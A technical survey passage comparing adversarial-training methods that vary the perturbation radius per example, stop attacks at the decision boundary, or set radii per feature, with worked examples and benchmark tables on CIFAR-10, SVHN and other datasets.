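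They reason that an attack of a given size raises the loss less on an example the model classifies confidently. In the two-region example, suppose the model's score is again ten times the height. A perturbation of 0.1 then raises the loss of an upper-class example from 0.31 to 0.69 in region A, but only from 0.00005 to 0.00012 in region B. The example in region B therefore has almost no influence on training until its radius is much larger.

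Fakorede and colleagues state this as a theorem about all first-order attacks, which seems too strong. It holds here because the score has the same slope everywhere. If a network's score fell steeply around a confident example, a small perturbation could raise that example's loss a lot.

Their second rule replaces m_i with a measure of how far the probabilities of all the classes are from that of the true class. With ten classes and their setting of α = 0.62, the radius is 8/255 when the model gives every class the same probability but, oddly, rises to 9.7/255 when the model is certain of a wrong class.

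Large radii make training difficult at the start, so training uses a radius of 4/255 for 80 epochs and the individual radii only for the last 30.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) sorts images into grades instead of calculating a radius for each. Misclassified images get a radius of zero. The others are sorted into three grades by margin, which DeepFool estimates on a network already trained at a radius of 8/255. The 40% with the smallest margins form the lowest grade, and the rest are split evenly between the other two.

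Estimating so many margins is slow, so in practice the method assigns each image a radius of 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255 based on the network's largest output score. To protect clean accuracy, the loss also pulls the model's outputs on clean images towards those of a second network trained at a radius of 6/255.

Their experiments suggest that which images get the small radius matters more than its exact size. Raising the lowest radius from 3/255 to 7/255 changed clean and robust accuracy by about half a point each. Doubling the score below which an image counts as close to the boundary raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 87.7% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.6% to 52.1%.

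### Full radius or none

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) presents TART, a method based on the direction of the perturbation instead of the distance to the decision boundary. The method assumes that images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along this surface, and a normal part, which leaves it. Yi and colleagues argue that training on perturbations with a large normal part distorts the decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy.

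The true surface for photographs is unknown, so they approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. For each training image, they vary one number in the code at a time and record the direction in which the reconstruction changes. Together, these directions approximate the surface near that image.

During training, PGD attacks every image at the full radius. TART then measures the tangential part of each perturbation and compares it with the batch median. It keeps the perturbed images at or above the median and uses the clean versions of the rest. Every ε_i is therefore either zero or the full radius, which avoids a second attack. Training takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training.

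TART needs the directions before training starts, so it can't use random crops or flips, which would change the images. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations made an average angle of 74 degrees with the estimated surface, and no angle was below 57 degrees. Even the perturbations that TART keeps are therefore mostly normal to the surface.

Yi and colleagues support their argument with a bound on the difference between a model's error on clean data and its error on the training distribution. The bound is four times the total variation distance between the two distributions, and that distance is 1 when they don't overlap. Since error rates can't differ by more than 1, the bound is useful only for distances below a quarter. If the perturbed half of TART's training images lies entirely off the surface, the distance is one half, so the bound gives no information.

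Their experiment on artificial data is more convincing. They placed points on a hemisphere, where the tangential directions are known exactly, and compared TART with a reversed version that perturbed the examples TART would leave clean. TART had higher average clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. With four classes in 100 dimensions and a radius of 0.03, clean accuracy was 95.3% for TART and 91.9% for the reversed version, and robust accuracy was 63.1% and 57.5%. Both versions perturbed the same number of examples, so the difference doesn't come simply from training on more clean data.

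### Results under stronger attacks

The table compares each method with standard adversarial training from the same set of results. All attacks use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. C&W is a version of PGD that directly raises the score of a wrong class relative to the true one.

| Method | Dataset and network | Attack | Clean accuracy, standard → method | Robust accuracy, standard → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
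| IAAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 86.9% → 91.3% | 44.8% → 46.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD, direct and transferred | 85.1% → 84.4% | 46.5% → 47.2% |
| MMA, later test | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 86.2% → 86.3% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| CAT, cross-entropy loss | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3% → 93.5% | 52.7% → 73.4% |
| CAT, cross-entropy loss | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | C&W | 87.3% → 93.5% | 50.7% → 61.9% |
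| Vulnerability-aware, main rule | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 86.2% → 86.8% | 51.9% → 54.2% |
| Moderate-margin | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 83.5% → 85.3% | 47.7% → 48.5% |
| Moderate-margin | SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 92.5% → 93.5% | 50.1% → 52.1% |
| TART | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10, no augmentation | AutoAttack | 81.5% → 83.5% | 35.9% → 36.6% |

The PGD results for IAAT, MMA and CAT are mainly of historical interest, because IAAT and the original MMA paper predate AutoAttack and the 2020 version of CAT doesn't use it. Balaji and colleagues also report two clean accuracies, 91.3% and 90.7%, for what appears to be the same IAAT model.

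Fakorede and colleagues later tested MMA with AutoAttack. MMA scored 57.1% under PGD, one point above standard adversarial training, but 44.5% under AutoAttack, 7.4 points below it. They were testing a rival to their own method and report only one configuration, but the drop is large enough that it is hard to dismiss. The flat loss that Ding and colleagues had seen during development may explain why PGD overestimated MMA's robustness.

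Ding and colleagues had looked for this problem on 100 test images with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and found nothing that PGD had missed. But in Fakorede and colleagues' test, MMA scored 59.9% under SPSA, higher than under PGD, so SPSA would not have revealed the weakness there either.

CAT's 73.4% is also suspect. None of its training radii exceeded 8/255, yet it scored over 20 points higher at that radius than a model trained at 8/255 throughout. Changing the attack's loss to C&W lowered CAT's score by 11.5 points. Cheng and colleagues note that models trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W. They also ran PGD for up to 500 steps, and the score fell by only about two points, but that doesn't rule out a problem with PGD's loss. A version of CAT with a mixed loss did better against C&W, at 71.7%.

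The later methods show smaller gains, but these were measured under AutoAttack. Vulnerability-aware radii also raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.9% to 49.7% on SVHN and from 17.9% to 19.8% on Tiny ImageNet. However, these models were also trained at a radius of 4/255 for the first 80 epochs. Part of the gain could come from that schedule, since gradually increasing a uniform radius had already helped at 24/255.

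Liang and colleagues tested individual radii more directly by replacing them with a uniform radius while still leaving misclassified images unperturbed, and robustness fell. On SVHN, however, TRADES was more robust than moderate-margin training under AutoAttack (53.4% against 52.1%), but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

TART's results are the most recent. It also raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 49.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 25%. But its CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, scoring 35.9% under AutoAttack, 16 points below Fakorede and colleagues' similar network, which was trained with random crops and flips. TART's two-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 might shrink against a baseline trained with crops and flips.

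### Smaller radii or more attention near the boundary

Most of these methods give small radii to examples near the boundary, usually because a large perturbation there may change the true class. Fakorede and colleagues add that even a small perturbation substantially raises the loss of these examples.

Another argument for small radii comes from lending. When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision, known as recourse. Adversarial training makes this change larger by pushing the decision boundary away from the examples. If training at a uniform radius of 0.5 succeeds, every rejected applicant in the training data needs a change of at least 0.5. With an individual radius of 0.1, an applicant near the boundary might need only 0.1.

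Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, found that adaptive methods improved robustness with little effect on how much an applicant must change to get a favorable decision. They also warn that easy recourse isn't always good for the applicant. An applicant might change the model's decision without becoming any more likely to repay, which would harm both borrower and lender. In tabular data, such a change can be hard to tell from a real improvement.

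Ding and colleagues worry instead that training neglects examples near the boundary, as PGD training did in their experiment at a large uniform radius. MMA also uses small perturbations near the boundary, but it keeps trying to increase each example's margin until the margin exceeds d_max. Vulnerability-aware training, by contrast, attacks distant examples harder. Cheng and colleagues' theory partly supports Ding and colleagues, because its bound on test error depends mostly on the examples with the smallest margins.

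Which approach is better depends on why a margin is small. If another class is close by, a smaller radius is right, because no model could do better. If the model has put its boundary in the wrong place, a smaller radius leaves the mistake uncorrected, and training should emphasize the example more.

On CIFAR-10, the second explanation probably covers more cases, because attacks at 8/255 cause trained models to misclassify images far more often than they change an image's true class.

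Giving more attention to difficult examples has not worked reliably, though. GAIRAT and MAIL keep a uniform radius but give examples near the boundary more weight in the loss. In Fakorede and colleagues' tests, both scored above 60% under PGD, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT fell to 42.3% and MAIL to 47.1%, compared with 51.9% for standard training. Yi and colleagues found no such drop for GAIRAT, which scored 36.0% under AutoAttack against 35.9% for standard training. They trained without data augmentation, so the harm may depend on the training recipe.

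### When the radius preserves a mistake

A method that sets ε_i from the current boundary assumes the boundary is roughly in the right place. Suppose the classes in region B lie at heights 1.0 and −1.0, but the model's boundary is at 0.9 instead of 0. Suppose also that the model's score is ten times the height above its boundary.

At a uniform radius of 0.1, the attack moves the upper class to 0.9, onto the boundary, and the lower class to −0.9. The upper-class examples then have a high loss and the lower-class examples have almost none, so training correctly moves the boundary down.

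Now suppose each radius equals the example's current margin, which is 0.1 for the upper class and 1.9 for the lower class. The attack moves both classes onto the boundary at 0.9. Their losses are equal and push the boundary in opposite directions, so training leaves it at 0.9 and doesn't correct the model.

The methods' built-in limits help with this. In MMA, a d_max of 1.0 removes the lower-class examples from the hinge term, so the upper-class examples can push the boundary to 0. If d_max is above 1.9, both classes stay in the hinge term and their pulls cancel, although the loss on clean examples still favours moving the boundary down. The upper limit on the radii in CAT works much like the hinge.

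IAAT has no such limit, but its radii start equal and grow in small steps. If the model learns quickly enough, the boundary can move to the middle before the lower-class radii reach it.

Rules based on confidence have a related weakness. A model may have low confidence on a rare kind of image only because it has seen few of them, and it is then trained less to resist perturbations of the images it handles worst. TART also depends on how well the autoencoder represents each type of image, although it doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. If the autoencoder represents a type poorly, TART may keep the wrong perturbations.

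### One number for every direction

Even the best ε_i can't account for margins that vary with direction. Suppose the bearings from the first example come from small motors, and a second group comes from large ones. The first sensor behaves the same way in both groups, but the second reads ±0.5 for small motors and ±2 for large motors.

A model that relies on the second reading has a margin of 0.5 for every small-motor bearing and 2 for every large-motor bearing. An adaptive method can learn radii of 0.5 and 2 for the two groups, adjusting to where each example lies in the input space, whereas a uniform radius that is safe for both groups can't exceed 0.5.

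But a radius of 0.5 lets training change the first reading of a small-motor bearing by at most half a unit, although the classes are ten units apart in that reading. Protecting the bearing against a shift of four units in the first reading would require ε_i = 4, and the attack could then reverse the second reading too. No single value of ε_i allows a change of 4 in the first reading and only 0.4 in the second. TART has the same limitation because it examines the direction of a perturbation but then either keeps or removes the whole perturbation.

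## Perturbations that stop at the decision boundary

Methods that store a radius for each example have to search for it, and the stored value goes out of date as the decision boundary moves. An alternative is to keep one ε and stop the attack when it reaches the boundary. This makes ε only an upper limit, so raising it does not affect an example whose attack has already stopped at the boundary.

Pagliardini and colleagues propose uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP), a method of this kind that replaces the loss in the attack with the model's uncertainty. Friendly adversarial training, an earlier method, keeps the loss but stops the attack soon after the model makes a mistake.

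### Following the uncertainty

UDP measures uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{c} p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Here p_c(x) is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. With two classes it peaks at log 2, about 0.69, where both have a probability of one half, which is exactly on the decision boundary. One step of the attack is

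$$\delta^{i+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^{i}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta H(x+\delta^{i}))\big)$$

This is the PGD step with H in place of the loss. In region A of the two-region example, suppose again that the model's score is ten times the height. An upper-class point at height 0.1 has an entropy of 0.58. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves it to 0.05 (entropy 0.66) and the second to the boundary (0.69), where the gradient is zero and the point stops moving. With a step size of 0.04, it would reach 0.02 and then alternate between −0.02 and 0.02. PGD took the same point to −0.4, well past the other class.

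The attack starts from zero perturbation. For each update, UDP takes a random number of steps between 1 and K − 1, where K is a fixed maximum. The model then trains on the perturbed example with its original label. A variant called UDPR adds the loss on the clean example. UDP can also compute uncertainty from the averaged predictions of several networks, but the main experiments use one network.

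If the boundary in region B is wrongly at 0.9, attacks that always reach the boundary leave it there, as do radii equal to the current margins. If the attacks instead take a random number of steps, the lower-class points mostly end up far below 0.9 and the upper-class points end up just above it, so the boundary moves down.

UDP doesn't use the label to find the perturbation, so it treats misclassified points differently from PGD. Suppose the boundary in region A is at 0.3, so the model misclassifies the upper-class point at 0.1. PGD moves the point down and increases its loss, while UDP moves it up towards the boundary and reduces its loss. The model therefore trains on an easier version of an example it already gets wrong. This may help early in training, when most predictions are poor, but it also weakens the training signal for correcting the mistake.

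### A convergence theorem in one dimension

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that UDP moves the boundary towards the midpoint between two classes, in expectation and regardless of ε. They prove this for a very simple setting, where each input is a single number, the classes have means μ₁ and μ₂, and the classifier is a threshold ω. The best threshold is the midpoint, ω* = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

In each round, UDP perturbs one example from each class. The proof assumes that each perturbed example ends up, on average, halfway between its starting point and the current threshold, so the two averages are (μ₁ + ω)/2 and (μ₂ + ω)/2. An oracle, an idealised stand-in for the learning algorithm, then picks a point uniformly at random between the two perturbed examples. The average of that point is

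$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{\mu_1+\omega}{2}+\frac{\mu_2+\omega}{2}\Big)=\frac{\omega+\omega^*}{2}$$

The threshold moves a fraction η of the way to the oracle's point, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega_{\text{next}}]=(1-\eta)\,\omega+\eta\,\frac{\omega+\omega^*}{2}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)\omega+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\omega^*$$

With η = 0.5, a threshold at 0.9 in region B moves on average to 0.675 after one round, and each further round removes another quarter of the average remaining distance. In any single run with a constant η, however, the oracle's random choices keep the threshold moving around.

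This proof relies heavily on the oracle. Without any perturbation, the oracle's point would on average lie at ω*, and the threshold would approach the midpoint faster than with UDP. The theorem therefore shows that UDP does no harm at a large ε, but it doesn't show that UDP finds a better boundary than ordinary training. PGD does cause harm at a large ε, because its perturbed examples swap sides once ε exceeds half the distance between the means.

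The halfway assumption also doesn't follow from the algorithm. With K = 10 and steps of 0.05, a correctly placed boundary in region A is two steps from each class, so eight of the nine possible step counts take the example to the boundary. If the boundary is at 0.05 instead of 0, it moves back toward 0 at about a third of the speed the theorem predicts. It still moves in the right direction because perturbed examples from the class further from the boundary stop further from it on average.

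### More than two classes

The argument that the attack stops at the boundary holds for two classes but not in general. This follows from how entropy behaves; Pagliardini and colleagues do not report it. On a boundary between two of C classes, where the model assigns each a probability of one half and the others zero, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The maximum is log C, which is about 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so an attack that maximizes entropy may not stop at the boundary.

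Suppose an attack reaches a point where the true class and one rival each have a probability of 0.5. If a further step gives the true class 0.2 and two rivals 0.4 each, entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.05, so UDP takes that step even though it crosses the boundary. The attack can also stop before the boundary. If the true class has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.79, but the model is still far from misclassifying the image. How often either happens depends on the network, and could be measured directly by counting the perturbed training images that the model misclassifies.

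A visual check on CIFAR-10 suggests that UDP doesn't usually go far past the boundary. When Pagliardini and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps with no limit on the radius, the images were still recognisable to people, unlike those produced by PGD. That makes label changes less likely, but it doesn't show where the perturbed images lay relative to the model's boundary.

Entropy can also be high where there is no training data. With a Gaussian process classifier, UDP moved points in a two-dimensional dataset both towards the boundary and towards empty parts of the plane. Training on points in the empty parts might be useful, since it teaches the model about inputs it hasn't seen, but moving points there doesn't find the margin.

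### Simulations

UDP performed much better than PGD and TRADES on the two-dimensional datasets where those methods did poorly. In the Narrow Corridor, it used a radius twice as large as theirs and still placed the boundary close to the middle along the whole length. In the dataset with two very different gaps, the boundary moved less during training than with PGD and mostly stayed near the correct position. The Gaussian process classifier, trained with UDP at ε = 1, also kept almost the same boundary it had learned from clean data.

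UDP also came close to the largest-margin boundary on the dataset where one coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, but with a narrow margin. The largest-margin boundary needs both coordinates, so UDP may be able to handle margins that vary by direction.

However, stopping at the boundary doesn't solve the problem with the narrow and wide Gaussian features. The average example of class +1 is at 0.2 on the narrow feature and 1.0 on the wide one, and the standard classifier's score for it reaches zero when both features fall by 0.33. At ε = 0.2, the attack can't move the example that far, so UDP doesn't stop early. If it takes enough steps to reach the ε limit, it reduces the narrow feature's average to zero, just as PGD does.

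### Results under AutoAttack

Pagliardini and colleagues trained image classifiers at a range of radii and chose each method's settings by average robust accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at different ℓ∞ test radii, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.03 is slightly below 8/255. Data augmentation means random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips.

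| Dataset | Test radius | PGD | TRADES | UDP | UDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 0.01 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 0.03 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 33.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 0.01 | 72.9 | – | 76.9 | 74.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 0.03 | 47.6 | – | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN, no augmentation | 0.01 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| SVHN, no augmentation | 0.03 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 40.3 |
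| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 49.6 | 40.0 |

UDP beats PGD at the smallest test radius on every dataset, but at the largest it is ahead only on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. With augmentation, which most people use, its two-point lead at 0.03 becomes a deficit of more than ten points. UDP's clean accuracy is higher, at 87.5% compared with 83.8% for PGD.

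Pagliardini and colleagues also report the average of clean and robust accuracy, and they choose settings separately for that measure. At radius 0.03 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, UDP's best average is 55.7%, compared with 54.9% for TRADES and 52.6% for PGD. For the models in the table trained with augmentation, the average at the same radius is 62.3% for UDP and 65.7% for PGD. The measure favors methods with high clean accuracy, since a model with 95% clean accuracy and no robustness would score 47.5%.

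Under ℓ2 attacks, UDP does best on Fashion-MNIST, with 27.5% at radius 1.5 compared with 2.8% for PGD. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it is one point ahead of PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 but four points behind at 1.0.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether UDP learns a wider range of features. They froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new classifier on the networks' internal features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 45.3% with UDP's features, 42.6% with PGD's and 42.5% with those from standard training. UDP's higher clean accuracy can't fully explain this result, because standard training normally has the highest clean accuracy and its features did no better than PGD's. But features can transfer well for many reasons, so the result is only indirect evidence of a better boundary.

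UDP also did well with little data. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and with perturbations applied to the network's internal features instead of the pixels, UDP reached 52.5% clean accuracy, compared with 48.2% for standard training and 37.3% for PGD.

The comparison on Fashion-MNIST is less convincing. UDP had higher clean accuracy than standard training once its network was wide enough, but the standard network kept its original width and might also have improved if widened.

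### What lower sensitivity to ε means for UDP

Clean accuracy falls more slowly with UDP as ε grows, and it was higher than with PGD and TRADES across the radii that Pagliardini and colleagues tried. For the augmented CIFAR-10 models, training with UDP at ε = 0.08 gave higher clean accuracy than training with PGD at ε = 0.03.

The Fashion-MNIST results are an even clearer sign that UDP doesn't use its full radius, which makes the nominal radius a poor guide to the perturbations the model trained on. The selected UDP model was trained at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. A model trained on the worst perturbations of that size could only guess, but UDP's clean accuracy was 82.3%.

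This makes ε easier to choose if the goal is high clean accuracy with some protection against small attacks. It helps less if the model has to withstand a larger attack of a given size, because raising UDP's ε doesn't guarantee training on perturbations of that size. The weak results at the larger test radii fit this explanation.

Some of the sensitivity to ε may also have moved to the step size and K. With steps of 0.05 and K = 10, no perturbation can exceed 0.45, whatever ε is. Drawing the number of steps at random also weakens the average attack, even for examples far from the boundary. Running PGD with the same random step counts would show how much of UDP's clean accuracy comes from weaker attacks and how much from following entropy.

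### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed stopping the attack near the decision boundary in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Their method, friendly adversarial training, runs ordinary PGD but checks the model's prediction before every step. Once the model misclassifies the example, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the model never misclassifies it, the attack runs all K steps. Setting τ equal to K gives standard adversarial training.

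In region A, with steps of 0.05, PGD first causes a mistake at height −0.05. With τ = 0 the attack stops there, and with τ = 2 it continues to −0.15. That is past the lower class at −0.1, so even a small τ can be too large where the gap between the classes is narrow. The right τ also depends on the step size, because τ counts steps, not distance.

Stopping early is reasonable because once a perturbation causes a misclassification, finding one further from the example with a higher loss doesn't change robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a tighter bound on the robust error than the corresponding one for training on the perturbations with the highest loss.

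They argue that standard adversarial training is difficult because the attack mixes examples from different classes. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, an internal layer's outputs for the two classes overlapped heavily after a 20-step PGD attack, but much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. They note that the mixing may not appear in the pixels, which fits the wide pixel distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. But any successful attack makes an image look like another class to the network, so the overlap doesn't show that the images had become ambiguous.

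τ controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose from 0 to 10, while robust accuracy stopped improving at about τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3. Small values also save computation, especially early in training, when most attacks succeed quickly. As the model becomes more robust, attacks need more steps, so the training examples get harder without a set schedule.

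### Friendly training at larger radii

Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity to ε by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 and measuring robust accuracy at fixed test radii. Standard adversarial training effectively failed above about 0.06, where its robust accuracy dropped sharply. Friendly adversarial training kept much higher clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy against attacks of 16/255 increased with the training radius. On SVHN, standard training failed above about 0.03.

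Both failures began at radii too small for the balls around training images of different classes to overlap. Yang and colleagues found that overlap begins at a radius of 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. Friendly training may therefore help mainly because its attacks start weak and get stronger, much like gradually increasing a uniform radius.

Friendly training with τ = 3 also performed worse once ε exceeded 0.09. The step size in these experiments was ε/10, so a larger radius also took the attack further past the boundary after the first misclassification. When ε exceeded about 0.075, both friendly and standard training did badly against the C&W attack.

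The main results use larger networks and attacks at 8/255.

| Network and method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet-32-10, friendly | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet-32-10, friendly | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
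| WideResNet-34-10, friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

Friendly training lost only about two points of clean accuracy when the radius doubled, and at 16/255 it was more robust than standard training and had almost the same clean accuracy. In their survey, Bai and colleagues list the 49.9% result beside a radius of 16/255, but that was the training radius. The improvement over TRADES was much smaller and disappeared under the C&W attack.

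### Independent tests

Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but they didn't use AutoAttack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* to compare training settings on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and with three schedules that increased τ during training. Stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than one point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

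Friendly training therefore loses about two points of robust accuracy and gains three or four points of clean accuracy. That may be worthwhile, but a slightly smaller uniform radius might give a similar result. Pang and colleagues also found that a small change in weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, so differences of one or two points between papers with different training settings are weak evidence about early stopping.

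Friendly training also works on other kinds of network. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) applied it with τ = 1 to a large vision transformer, which classifies an image by processing it as a sequence of patches. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.1% to 94.2%, and robust accuracy was about 47%, similar to the result for a wide ResNet.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) uses early-stopped examples alongside examples from the full attack. The early-stopped example, taken as soon as the model misclassifies the perturbed image, replaces the clean image in the training loss. The aim is to recover clean accuracy without giving up much robustness.

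### Moving the boundary away from the nearest examples

UDP and friendly training stop where the attack's path meets the boundary, which may not be the boundary point nearest the example. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) look for the nearest point instead. They calculate how fast a training update moves the boundary away from each example. The speed depends on how much the update raises the true class's score at that point, relative to the score of its closest rival. The same increase moves the boundary further where those scores change slowly across the input space.

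They measured these speeds for one update of standard adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, using two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% robust accuracy. In both, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified examples with margins below 8/255, even though the update used those examples. This conflict between examples can arise even when every attack has a suitable length, and Ding and colleagues' theorem about fixed radii doesn't cover it.

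Their remedy, DyART, gives each margin R a cost of

$$h(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R}\quad\text{for } R<r_0,$$

and no cost beyond r₀. Here α controls how strongly training favours the smallest margins and is unrelated to the step size. The cost falls fastest when R is small, so an update that enlarges a small margin at the expense of a large one usually lowers the total. Xu and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences at several test radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. DyART has no fixed training radius, but α and r₀ still determine which margins get attention, and Xu and colleagues describe the best choice of cost function as an open problem.

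## Setting a radius for each feature or direction

Giving each example its own radius, or stopping the attack at the boundary, does not change the shape of the perturbation set. The small-motor bearings need a different shape that allows shifts of up to 4 in the first sensor reading but only 0.4 in the second.

### From one radius to a matrix

Erdemir and colleagues use the constraint ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, which can set a separate radius for each feature. If the matrix Ω is diagonal, it multiplies each component δ_i of the perturbation by Ω_ii, so feature i gets the radius ε/Ω_ii. With ε = 1, diagonal entries of 0.25 and 2.5 give the two readings radii of 4 and 0.4.

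Off-diagonal entries of Ω link features. Under the ℓ2 norm, they make the perturbation set a tilted ellipsoid, which reaches further in some combinations of features than in others. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, loan size and duration have a correlation of 0.62. If Ω follows that correlation and both features are measured in standard deviations, an ellipse with ε = 1 reaches 1.27 in the direction where both features rise and 0.62 in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

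### Scaling the inputs has the same effect

Multiplying the inputs by Ω and then using a uniform radius gives the same perturbations. If z = Ωx, a perturbation δ of x changes z by Ωδ, so the constraint describes an ordinary ball around z. For the bearings, Ω rescales the first reading from ±5 and the second from ±0.5, both to ±1.25. A radius of 1 on the new scale corresponds to 4 in the first reading and 0.4 in the second.

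Standardising or min-max scaling a table before adversarial training already sets a radius for each feature in the original units. Erdemir and colleagues standardise all their data first, so their uniform baseline has unequal radii in those units. Their experiments test whether adjusting the radii a second time helps.

Nonlinear scaling can also make the radius depend on a feature's value. In a test on breast cancer data, *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* replaces each measurement with its rank among the training cases, scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.08 then lets a measurement move past up to 8% of the cases. In the original units, this distance is larger where the cases are sparser.

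Scaling the inputs and reshaping the perturbation set can give different results in practice, because scaling also changes how the initial weights, learning rate and weight decay affect each feature. The network can represent the same classifiers either way, since its first layer can undo the scaling.

### The strongest perturbation in an ellipsoid

Suppose the loss is nearly linear around an example, so that a perturbation δ raises it by gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. Writing u for Ωδ gives an ordinary problem: find the u of length at most ε that makes gᵀΩ⁻¹u as large as possible. The best u points along (Ω⁻¹)ᵀg. In the original features, this is

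$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{(\Omega^\top\Omega)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top(\Omega^\top\Omega)^{-1}g}}$$

and the loss rises by ε√(gᵀ(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹g). If Ω is diagonal and feature i has radius r_i, the feature moves in proportion to r_i²g_i. A feature with five times the radius of another moves 25 times as far for the same gradient. Ordinary ℓ2 PGD on the scaled inputs follows this direction automatically, because the gradient with respect to z is (Ω⁻¹)ᵀg.

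Erdemir and colleagues describe a different attack. It steps along the plain gradient g and, if the perturbation leaves the ellipsoid, shrinks it towards zero until it fits. For example, if a linear loss has a gradient of 1 in both features and the radii are 0.1 and 0.5, the best perturbation moves the features by 0.02 and 0.49 and raises the loss by 0.51. The plain-gradient attack raises the loss by only 0.20, because it moves both features equally, by 0.098, which is almost the full radius of the first. More steps don't help on a linear loss, since shrinking a perturbation doesn't change its direction. Moving to the nearest point of the ellipsoid after each step would gradually turn the perturbation towards the best one.

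For a linear classifier, this attack points in the same direction as a uniform ℓ2 attack, whatever Ω is, so the two perturbations are identical if they have the same length. In a neural network, the gradient can change direction between steps, and the length of the perturbation depends on each example's gradient. The method may therefore work partly by giving each example its own radius.

Erdemir and colleagues also make a slip in their notation for the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀMδ). They factor M as UᵀU and set Ω = Uᵀ, but δᵀMδ equals ‖Uδ‖², so Ω should be U. The two choices are the same if U is symmetric, but not if it is triangular, as in the common Cholesky factorisation. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.8, moving both by one unit has a length of 1.05 with an upper-triangular U and 1.70 with its transpose. Uᵀ would be correct if M were UUᵀ, so the code may well be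 right.

The formula for the loss increase also gives a way to train without running an attack. Structured gradient regularisation adds a penalty on gᵀ(ΩᵀΩ)⁻¹g to the clean loss. This penalises steep slopes most in the directions where perturbations can go furthest. The method relies on the loss being nearly linear within the perturbation set, which is not the case for the upper-class point in region A of the two-region example. There, a linear estimate of the loss after a perturbation of 0.5 is 1.66, but the true loss is 4.02.

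### Choosing the matrix

Erdemir and colleagues try several ways of setting Ω. One makes each feature's radius proportional to the absolute Pearson correlation between that feature and the label. Another uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among the features according to how much each contributes. Both give more important features larger radii.
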